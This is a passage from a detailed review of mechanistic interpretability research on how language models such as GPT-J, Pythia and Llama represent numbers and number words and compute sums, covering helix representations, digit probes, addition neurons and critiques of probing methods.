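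The Chinese experiment gave a clearer result. From layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation was well ahead of the Chinese word that the model had to write. In arithmetic, the English word only matched the numeral. This difference makes it hard to argue that Llama 3 solves "8=5+" in English and translates the answer at the end.

### Changing a numeral with English number words

Wu and colleagues then tested whether a vector taken from English prompts could change an answer in numerals. For "4=1+", where the model would normally write "3", the procedure was roughly as follows:

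1. Run an English prompt that allows only one next number, such as "Eight equals to five plus", and save the vector at its last token, which stands for the upcoming "three". Do the same for a prompt that leads to "two".
2. Take the difference between the two vectors and multiply it by a constant.
3. Add the result to the vector at "+" in "4=1+", in the direction that turns three into two, and let the model continue.

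They made the change at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2. The change counted as successful only if the model wrote "2" and then corrected the equation by adding "+1", giving "4=1+2+1". Across the 846 additions, the success rate rose with the size of the constant and reached more than 90%.

The step from "three" to "two" therefore has much the same effect on numerals as on words. Wu and colleagues also take the "+1" as a sign that they had changed the model's reasoning. But "+1" is the correct continuation of "4=1+2" whoever wrote the "2", so it mainly shows that the change did not damage the model.

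Both layers are in the last quarter of the network, so the experiment reveals little about how the early layers process "ten" or "five". The same direction could also lead from one number to the next in both words and digits even if the vectors for "two" and "three" lie in a different region from those for "2" and "3".

### What number words and numerals share after the first MLP

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found an arrangement of this kind at the very start of the network. They studied attention heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "5" into "6". Such heads occur in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model. The detailed analysis covers head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers. The researchers traced one short path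 through this model:

logits = W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E t)

- W_E t is the embedding of token t.
- MLP0 is the MLP of layer 0.
- W_OV combines the two matrices that determine what the head copies.
- W_U is the unembedding matrix.

In Pythia, as in GPT-J, MLP0 receives the bare embedding, so its output at "ten" depends on that word alone. For one head to increment numerals, number words and months, this output presumably has to express their positions in a common way. Gould and colleagues proposed that it is a sum of two parts:

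r(i, s) = v_i + v_s

Here v_i stands for the position i in the sequence and v_s for the type of sequence. "Three", "3" and "March" would have the same v_i but different v_s.

They tested this by training two linear maps, one to extract the position and the other the type. The maps had to add up to the identity, so together they accounted for the whole vector. If the proposal is right, the position part of "3" plus the type part of "one" should give the vector for "three". On 500 held-out pairs of tokens, the combined vector always decoded to the right token.

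Roman numerals were a harder test because the maps had not been trained on them. Combining the position part of "VI" with "one" gave "six", and combining it with "January" gave "June". Nearly all the combinations worked, except those with I, V and X. For these, the maps returned the letters' positions in the alphabet (9, 22 and 24).

The most relevant result for "ten plus five" comes from a linear probe that Gould and colleagues trained on the numerals from 0 to 500 to predict a number's last digit. They then applied it to number words, ordinals such as "fifth", Roman numerals, months and days. It was right for 94 of 102 tokens. The errors were January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV. It made no errors on the number words, which included "one" to "nineteen". The probe therefore correctly predicted 0 for "ten" and 5 for "five", using vectors that the model computes before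 it uses any context.

The researchers found the same structure with a sparse autoencoder, a method that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a learned list. The autoencoder produced one feature for each last digit. The feature for 2 was present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "twelve", "second" and "February".

To check whether the head uses these features, the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7. The head then favoured "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such swaps worked 89% of the time for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for months. Swaps to a lower digit often failed because the head is biased towards larger numbers. The features did not work for days or letters.

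Position and type were also less cleanly separated than the decoding test suggests. When Gould and colleagues fed the recombined vectors to the successor head, it produced the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numerals. Evidently the position part still carried some information about the notation. The head uses the shared structure to count up by one, but they did not test whether the model also uses it to add five to ten.

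### Later tests of transfer between notations

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B. They trained a separate probe for each digit on numerals up to 2,000. Each probe predicts a point on a circle, where a digit d has the coordinates

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

so that 9 is next to 0, as on a clock with ten hours. On held-out numerals, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time, averaged over layers 3 to 31. The researchers then applied them to the words from "zero" to "fifty" without any further training. Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6% in layer 14.

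The transfer is far better than guessing, but it is weaker than in Pythia and peaks much later. This could be because these probes have to recover more than the last digit, or because 27 of the 51 words are hyphenated, like "twenty-two", and the model has to combine their tokens first. Levy and Geva give a single figure for all 51 words, so the probes may well read "ten" correctly in a much earlier layer.

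A probe trained on two number formats can end up with weights that happen to suit both, so its success is weaker evidence of a common representation than transfer from one format to the other. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes on Mistral 7B to predict the logarithm of a number written in decimal or scientific notation. Probes trained on both notations were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.998, but probes trained on less varied data transferred poorly, even within the same dataset.

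Other evidence suggests that the notations remain distinct. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, tested versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 equations such as "3*1-2=?" and on their spelled-out forms in English and Chinese, such as "three times one minus two equals?". A linear classifier applied to the vector at the last token distinguished both kinds of equation from ordinary text with 100% accuracy in every layer after the embeddings. But it also distinguished the equations in digits from those in words with 100% accuracy.

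This is compatible with the results for Pythia. If a vector is the sum of a part for the number and a part for the notation, a classifier can separate words from digits using only the notation part, and a probe can read the number using only the number part. Perfect separation doesn't show how large the difference between words and digits is, and Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether this difference has any causal effect.

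### A number's value and its digits

Even a single numeral, such as "911", can be a quantity in one text and a telephone number in another. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) examines how models deal with this ambiguity. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, and the paper compares these ratings with two measures of distance.

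The first is edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The second is numerical:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log(x + ε) − log(y + ε)|)

The constant ε is 0.0001 and prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Without it, the formula reduces to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The two measures can give very different results. The numbers 199 and 200 have a numerical distance of only 0.005, but their edit distance is 3 because all three digits differ. For 100 and 200, the numerical distance is 0.5 and the edit distance is only 1.

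Marjieh and colleagues converted both distances into similarities and used them to predict the ratings with a linear regression. They repeated the experiment with the numbers written in the form int(100) or str(100), which in programming marks a value as an integer or as text. The table gives the average share of the variation in the ratings that each model of similarity explained (R²).

| Prompt | Value and spelling | Value only | Spelling only |
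|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Value explained most of the variation, but spelling added 12 percentage points for plain numbers. Marking the numbers as integers reduced the influence of spelling but didn't remove it.

The same confusion led to errors in a practical task. The researchers asked the models for a test tube with a concentration close to 785 parts per million and offered one with 685 and one with 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with similar digits but the wrong value in 37% of such cases, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.02% for GPT-4o. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

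Marjieh and colleagues also trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one to predict numerical distance and the other to predict edit distance. Both used the vector at the end of the prompt in layer 25 of 32. The first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. For the second probe, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.65, respectively. Some overlap between the two distances is unavoidable because numbers with the same first digit are often close in value. The vector also comes from late in the network, after the model has compared the two numbers, so the probes cannot show whether value and spelling are already mixed at each number's own token.

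Levy and Geva's experiments on numerals provide better evidence on that question. Llama 3 8B receives each number up to 999 as a single token, but their probes could still recover the number's digits at that token. A probe for the whole value was exactly right less than 1% of the time. Probes for base-10 digits were much more accurate than probes for digits in most other bases.

The model's mistakes follow the same pattern. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got a single digit wrong. When the correct answer was 833, it was more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. A model that worked only with magnitudes would probably miss by small amounts.

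To test whether the model uses the digit representation, Levy and Geva changed it at layer 3. In "375 + 0 =", for example, they moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Editing the number's value directly, with a linear probe, worked in less than 1% of cases. The digit representation clearly affects the model's answer, but the low rate of exact results suggests that the model may also use other representations of the same number.

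A model can represent a number by its digits even when the number is written as a word. In Pythia, "twelve" shares a feature with "2" and "32" although the word contains no digit, so the feature must reflect twelve's place in the decimal system. One vector can also encode both digits and magnitude, as in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's representations of numbers.

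## How GPT-J represents a number after its first layer

A number's vector contains information about both its digits and its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a formula for the whole vector. They tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each prompt gave a short instruction, such as "Output ONLY a number.", followed by a sum, such as "10+5=". GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Most of the analysis covers GPT-J, because its simple MLPs make individual neurons easier to interpret. All the sums use numerals, so applying the results to "ten" depends on number words and numerals sharing structure, which Gould and colleagues found in a smaller Pythia model.

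### A line and several cycles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and saved the vectors after layer 0, the first of 28. They looked for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of values into waves and gives the strength of each. Here the series is the value of one vector entry for 0, then the same entry for 1, and so on up to 360. A wave with period 10 has the same height at 5, 15 and 25.

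Averaged over all entries of the vector, the transform had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with period 10 follows the last digit. But the method is fragile. Adding one more number to the series makes the peak at period 2 disappear, so the evidence for that period comes mainly from later experiments that changed the model's answers.

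The vectors also contain a trend that doesn't repeat. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The numbers from 0 to 99 lie in order along the first of these directions, almost evenly spaced. This pattern breaks at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The researchers concentrated on numbers below 100.

### The helix

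They combined the trend and the cycles in one formula:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

- h(a) is the vector at the token for the number a. In GPT-J it has 4,096 entries.
- B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number.
- C is a matrix with 4,096 rows and nine columns. The researchers fitted a separate C for each layer.

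Each cosine and sine pair maps the number to a point on a circle. Adding a straight direction to one circle produces a helix, the shape of a coil spring. The formula has four circles that share one straight direction, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalized helix. They included period 100 because that wave was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

The angle of a number on a circle with period T is 360° × a/T, minus any full turns. For 10 + 5 = 15, this gives:

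| Part of the helix | 10 | 5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight direction | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 36° | 18° | 54° |

In every row, the first two entries add up to the third. This works for any sum because the angles are proportional to the numbers, and it needs no separate carrying step. On the period-10 circle, 7 lies at 252° and 8 at 288°. These add up to 540°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 180°, the angle for a last digit of 5.

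Each circle separates some numbers better than others. On the period-100 circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 15 into 14 or 16. On the period-2 circle, 14 and 16 are both opposite 15. The numbers 15 and 25 fall at the same point on the period-2 and period-10 circles, but they are 36° apart on the period-100 circle. Sums above 99 go round the period-100 circle a second time, so 110 has the same four angles as 10 and differs from it only along the straight direction.

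GPT-J could in principle add numbers by adding their positions along a line, without using circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with a line fitted to the vectors after layer 0, which had an R² of 0.997. They added the positions of two numbers on the line and checked which number was closest to the result. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The test is preliminary, but it shows that a line can fit almost perfectly and still leave too little space between neighbouring numbers for exact addition.

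### Patching the helix into the model

With a fixed instruction, the vector at the first operand is the same whatever follows it, so there is one vector per number at each layer. The researchers used linear regression to find the C that best reproduced these vectors. They used activation patching to test whether the fitted vectors were good enough for the model to use. For 10 + 5, they would run "2+5=", replace the vector at "2" with the helix approximation for 10, and measure how much this changed the logit for "15".

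They averaged the difference over 100 pairs of prompts, all of which the model could answer correctly. For comparison, they also patched in the original vector and three other approximations. The table gives each method's best result across the layers, so the figures don't all describe the vector immediately after layer 0.

| Vector patched in | Logit difference | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
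| Original vector | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Four circles without the straight direction | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine PCA directions | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial (a, a², up to a⁹) | 3.09 | 37% |

The polynomial can fit a number's size, but not a pattern that repeats ten times between 0 and 99. Its poor result shows that size alone isn't enough. PCA keeps the nine directions with the most variation, regardless of what that variation represents. The helix did better with the same number of components, so it seems to capture what the model uses for addition and not just the largest differences between the vectors. Leaving out the straight direction worsened the result only slightly, probably because the period-100 circle also encodes a number's approximate size.

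In the reverse experiment, removing the helix's directions from the vector damaged the model's performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

A helix built from nine functions could overfit the 100 numbers it was fitted to. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in approximations for the other 20%, and it still did better than PCA. They also fitted a helix with only the period-100 circle, leaving out every number ending in 3. When they projected 93 into the fitted space, it landed between 89 and 95. The patching results held for the second operand too.

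On other calculations the helix did less well. The next table uses the same measure, again with the best layer for each method.

| Task | Original vector | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
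| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

PCA outperformed the helix on division, multiplication and solving for x, so the model's vectors evidently contain something useful for these tasks that the helix formula leaves out. On division, the polynomial matched the helix, so the circles may add little there beyond a number's size. The helix describes the information GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction well, but it doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers.

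### What layer 0 adds to the embedding

A helix is a much better substitute for GPT-J's representation of a number after layer 0 than before it. The input to layer 0 is just the token's embedding. Patching in the full embedding of "10" has the same effect as replacing the token, so no information about the number is missing at that point. Layer 0 changes the form of this information. GPT-J's first MLP, which receives only the embedding, could make this change by itself, but the patching experiment doesn't separate its contribution from that of attention.

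Embeddings already contain some of the cycles. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, which they call Fourier features, in the token embeddings of many pretrained models. A network they trained on addition from scratch developed no such features and was less accurate. When they gave a new network the embeddings of a pretrained model before training, it learned to add without errors on the test set.

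However, a strong wave doesn't guarantee that a number's remainder is easy to read. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, proved this with a simple construction. Write a number as n = r + 10m, so that 37 has r = 7 and m = 3, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = A·r + B·m

- r is the last digit, which a probe should read.
- m is the rest of the number.
- A and B are constants that set how much each part contributes.

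If B is small, the numbers form ten groups according to their last digit. As B grows, the groups spread out and overlap, until a linear classifier does hardly better than guessing. The total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers depends only on A, so it stays the same as B grows.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They measured how well a linear probe could read remainders from the embeddings, with chance scored as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100. The transformer scored 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 signal than the transformer but scored no better than chance.

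A list of how often each number occurs in the training text has peaks at the same periods, presumably because round numbers are common. The researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The transformer's embeddings kept their peaks, but the probe's accuracy at reading remainders fell to chance. This suggests that word frequencies alone can produce the peaks, but that the probe can read remainders only when the transformer has learned from the contexts in which numbers appear.

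This objection weakens arguments based on peaks alone, including the first step of the GPT-J analysis, but it doesn't affect the patching results, which don't depend on the peaks. Fu and colleagues also report that probes can recover a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 with near-perfect accuracy from the embeddings of pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. GPT-J's embeddings probably contain these remainders too.

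If so, why does the helix work so much better after layer 0? One possible explanation is that a probe needs to find only the remainder, while an approximation of the embedding has to supply whatever the MLP in layer 0 responds to. That may include details of the individual token that no smooth formula captures. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in GPT-J.

### From two helices to the sum

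Kantamneni and Tegmark call GPT-J's overall procedure the Clock algorithm, after a method that earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on addition that wraps around, as hours do. In their account, it has four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
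4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with help from a few heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads at the last token had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these 20 heads mainly carry the operands, five contribute the sum directly to the output, and four do some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs were enough to produce 95% of the effect of all 28. These include the MLPs in layers 14, 16, 17 and 18, but not the one in layer 15.

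The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce outputs that increasingly resemble a helix for the sum, and they affect the answer mostly through later components. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affect the logits more directly. This difference is the basis for separating steps 3 and 4. The inputs to individual neurons show the same shift, depending mainly on the two operands in earlier layers and on their sum in later ones.

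The helix also helps explain the model's mistakes. Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Zhou, Fu and colleagues report in the slides for *Pretrained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that 93% of GPT-J's errors are multiples of 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J's errors of 10 come from the final step. The most common period in the output logits is 10, so when the logit for 15 is high, the logits for 5 and 25 are also somewhat raised. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high. The researchers ruled out a forgotten carry because answers that were 10 too low were not especially common when the last digits of the operands added up to 10 or more.

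Other models can divide the work differently. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" until it solved 99.74% of new examples. Between layers 20 and 30, its provisional answer was often within 10 of the right one but rarely exact. Later layers refined this answer. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers for this prompt. MLPs mainly contributed the approximate size of the answer through waves with long periods, and attention mainly contributed remainders through waves with short periods. Filtering the short periods out of the MLP outputs, or the long ones out of the attention outputs, did not reduce accuracy. These results concern the answer in the later layers, not the operands in the early ones.

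### The step that combines the angles

The least certain part of the account is how the MLPs add two angles. Attention can easily add the two helices as vectors, but that doesn't add the angles. On the period-10 circle, 10 is the point (1, 0) and 5 is the point (−1, 0). Their sum is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which has no angle at all. To get the angle for 15, the model has to multiply. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that it uses identities such as

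cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

On the period-100 circle, the number 10 is at x = 36° and the number 5 is at y = 18°. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives 0.809 × 0.951 − 0.588 × 0.309, or about 0.588, which is the cosine of 54°, the angle for 15. Researchers could not find this calculation in GPT-J. Small networks can learn other ways to add on a circle, so finding a helix at the input and another at the output doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other.

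Llama 3.1 8B fits this account less well. The helix works well at its operand tokens, but a helix for the sum has less effect at the last token than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use a modified algorithm because it has gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two different weighted sums of the vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the results. Such a neuron could form products like those in the identity directly.

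Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fits this idea. They located the addition at the last token in layer 18 of 32. Just before that layer's MLP, they could change either operand separately and get the matching new answer. Just after it, this worked much less well, and the result was available instead. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, perform most of the addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%.

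The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a vector in its own direction, with a length that depends on the operands, and the vectors in each group combine to point to the angle of the sum. The extra periods of 20 and 50 may partly explain why a helix with only four circles describes Llama's last token less well.

Llama also uses these neurons to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the vector from such questions into ordinary sums, the model wrote the intermediate number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The number added in these questions is written as a word, so Llama evidently uses the same mechanism for some number words as for numerals.

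In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one operand from each of their two readings, as multiplying the operands requires. In plain sums, however, all 28 respond to both operands in both readings, so the calculation is less tidy than the identity. GPT-J has no gated MLPs, so it must combine the angles in some other way.

### Digit circles and the number line

Levy and Geva describe number vectors in Llama 3 8B with a separate circle for each digit. Their circle for the last digit is the same as the helix's period-10 circle. Their circle for the tens digit differs slightly from the period-100 circle because it puts both 10 and 15 at 36°, while the helix puts 10 at 36° and 15 at 54°.

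Probes can't easily distinguish these two descriptions. On the period-100 circle, a number lies at most 32.4° past the point for its tens digit. A probe that rotates the circle back by half that angle leaves every number within 16.2° of the right digit. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the probe could read every tens digit correctly even if the model had only the smooth circle. Levy and Geva's change to the vectors doesn't distinguish the descriptions either. Moving the tens digit of 375 to the opposite side of its circle should give 325, and so should half a turn on the period-100 circle. For numbers below 100, the two accounts are therefore compatible.

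Both papers also give similar reasons why a model would use circles. Levy and Geva point out that a 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but is too small to change any digit if each is represented separately. When they asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time when the last digit differed, 3% when the tens digit did and 8% when the hundreds digit did. A model that compared only sizes should have made most of its mistakes on the last digit.

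The probing results are less informative about the first layers. Levy and Geva averaged their results from layer 3 onwards because the models need a few layers to combine the parts of numbers that span several tokens. Llama splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, and Mistral 7B receives every digit as a separate token. Levy and Geva's digit probes were 92% accurate in Mistral as well, so digit circles also appear when the model has to combine the digits first.

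Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) propose in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that models encode a number's value along a straight line. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on sums of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. A linear probe at the last digit of each operand predicted the logarithm of its value, and the predictions correlated strongly with the true values in every layer, including the first. But fewer than half of the predictions in any layer were within 1% of the right number, and a nonlinear probe was not clearly better.

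At layer 0, this study's probe predictions for Llama 2 7B depended mostly on how many digits a number had. By layer 10, they were close to the true values. The model receives these numbers one digit at a time, so the predictions probably improved because it combines the digits over several layers. This improvement doesn't show that a number with its own token, such as "10" in GPT-J, also starts as a rough estimate.

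A helix includes a straight direction that a linear probe can find, so there is no conflict over what the vectors contain. The disagreement is about which part the model uses, and one experiment by Zhu and colleagues counts against the straight direction. They gave Mistral 7B the sum 5678 + 1234. At the token "7", a probe can read the partial number 567. They replaced the layer 8 vector at this token with the one from the same position in 9999, where the partial number is 999. If the model used the partial number, the first operand should have become something like 9998. The model answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so only the tens digit of the first operand had changed.

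Their evidence that models use the line comes from changing the answer. In Mistral 7B, they pushed the last token's vector along the direction that their probe had found for the result. When they did this in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger number counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but not that the model can add exactly with it. It also doesn't show how the early layers represent the operands.

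### Ribbons, tori and carries at the end of the prompt

Two other geometric studies examine later stages of the calculation. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 4B add three ten-digit numbers, and looked mainly at the last of its 36 layers. The model writes such answers one digit at a time. Its vectors formed a cluster for each digit it was about to write, with smaller groups within each cluster for carries of 0, 1 and 2. When the model made an error, its vector often lay between neighbouring clusters. These findings concern how the model turns a result into text, and they neither support nor contradict the helix at the operand tokens.

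*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark, but only at the equals sign and from layer 4 onwards. It compared how well different shapes described the vectors for quantities such as the operands, the sum and the carry. All 338 comparisons with a clear result favoured either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the helix. The plain helix they tested had only one circle, so a ribbon's better fit isn't evidence against the helix with four circles.

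A shape found for one quantity may come from a related one. For example, the last digits of the two operands determine the last digit of the answer. The researchers removed such related quantities from the vectors and fitted the shapes again. They attribute a shape to a quantity only if the evidence for it became stronger, which happened in 19% of 1,330 cases. Overlap is likely at the equals sign, where the vector can hold both operands and the answer. The first operand's token comes before the rest of the sum, so neither the second operand nor the answer can produce the circles found at that token.

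Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the shapes matter for the models' answers. Removing the directions that a shape occupies lowered accuracy on addition by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J and 2.0 in Llama. The effect was usually largest around the middle of the network. At layer 4, removing even the larger set of directions found by their probes changed average accuracy by at most two points in any of the three models, as expected if information about the operands has not yet reached the equals sign.

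## What probes can read at each layer: the operator, the form of the sum and the answer

Almost any property of a sum can be read from the vector at the equals sign if the standard is low enough. Kumar and colleagues counted a quantity as readable when the average vector changed with its value more than chance would produce, and 89% of their 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity met this standard. The depth at which a probe becomes accurate is more informative, and it differs between the operator, the order of the operands, the carries and the answer.

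### The operator after the attention of layer 0

In an expression with two operators, such as 2+3×4, the model has to work out which to apply first. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) looks for this information in the 28-layer model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The prompts combine three numbers from 1 to 9 with two operators, one for addition or subtraction and one for multiplication or division, in six arrangements with and without brackets. The study kept only the 4,401 of 8,547 prompts that the model answered correctly.

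They then trained a logistic probe on the vectors at the two operators, before and after the attention of layer 0, to predict whether an operator applies first or second. They used 80% of the vectors for training and the rest for testing. They report a single accuracy, 100%, and conclude that the model encodes precedence after this attention step.

Before attention, the vector at "+" is just the token's embedding, so a probe there can only learn that multiplication is usually done before addition. If all six arrangements are equally common, this rule is right for two thirds of the operators. Any improvement after attention has to come from the context, but that includes simple facts such as whether another operator appears earlier in the text. The probe might therefore rely on an operator's position rather than on any information about precedence.

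| Expression | Text up to the first operator | First operator applies |
|---|---|---|
| (2+3)×4 | (2+ | first |
| 2+(3×4) | 2+ | second |
| (2×3)+4 | (2× | first |
| 2×(3+4) | 2× | second |
| 2+3×4 | 2+ | second |
| 2×3+4 | 2× | first |

Across these six arrangements, position alone gives the right label only half the time, so it could not explain the result if the probe saw all six equally often. The probe also could not have scored 100% on them. "2×(3+4)" and "2×3+4" are identical up to the multiplication sign, and the causal mask hides everything after it, so the vector at that sign is the same in both expressions even though the correct labels differ. With equal numbers of each arrangement, the best possible score is 11 out of 12, or about 92%.

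The probe could score 100% if its data left out some arrangements. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues explain the task with the pair "(2+3)×4" and "(2×3)+4". In both, the operator that comes first is also applied first, so position alone would give 100%. A merged token could also help the probe reach 100%. If the tokenizer joins the multiplication sign to the bracket after it, the token itself reveals the bracket and the probe depends less on attention. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report neither the score before attention nor a baseline that uses only position, so the 100% is weak evidence that layer 0 works out precedence.

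Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't help much here. With nine numbers, four operators and an optional opening bracket, there are at most 72 different texts up to and including the first operator. For first operators, almost all the vectors in the test set must therefore also be in the training set.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also tried to change the order of operations. In "3+4×5", they swapped single entries between the vectors at the two operators in layer 0 and measured how much each swap raised the logit of 35, the left-to-right result. They then swapped the most effective entries together until 35 became the top answer. This worked in several cases, but they give no success rate. Fully exchanging the operators would give 3×4+5, or 17, so a simple exchange does not explain the answer 35. However, they selected the entries for their effect on 35 from the thousands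 in each vector. The same search might also produce wrong answers unrelated to precedence, and testing this would be a useful control.

### Switching off attention one layer at a time

In a separate experiment, the researchers took prompts the model had answered correctly and set the attention output of one layer at a time to zero. The model got 95.7% of the prompts wrong without layer 0's attention, 42.2% without layer 1's, 21.1% without layer 5's and 24.2% without layer 7's. Removing the attention output of layers after 19 had little effect.

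Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues suggest that layer 0 has a key role in establishing the structure of the expression. The experiment shows that the model needs the attention in layer 0, but not why. This attention affects the vectors in any text, and replacing its output with zeros removes everything it adds, including whatever is the same for all prompts. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training. Mean ablation would have kept the common part, and a test on ordinary sentences would have shown whether the damage is specific to arithmetic.

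In the same study, the layer at which an intermediate result could be read depended heavily on the method. To solve "2+3×3", the model might first compute 9 and then 11. The logit lens ranked the intermediate result (here 9) first for 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts, always after an MLP in layers 16 to 27. A linear probe predicted the intermediate result with a high R² from just after layer 0.

The model probably did not compute the 9 in layer 0 and then leave it unused for 15 layers. A regression can reach a high R² from a rough estimate of the operands' sizes, while the lens detects a result only once the vector makes that exact number a likely output token. Switching off attention made the intermediate results appear less often in the lens. The paper's text lists layers 5, 11 and 19 as the most important, but the caption of the corresponding chart lists 9, 13 and 19.

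### The operator at the last token

To add or subtract correctly, the model needs information about the operator at the last token, but a vector at the operator's own token shows only what is encoded there. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) examined the last token in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. The prompts had the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". In 500 of the sums, the operands and the result were all 99 or less, and the other 500 used larger numbers.

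The researchers applied the logit lens after every attention step and every MLP. In the readings taken after the MLPs, the combined probability of all number tokens rose sharply around layer 9, which they interpret as a first sign that the model recognizes a numerical task. The numbers the lens showed at this depth had little to do with the right answer.

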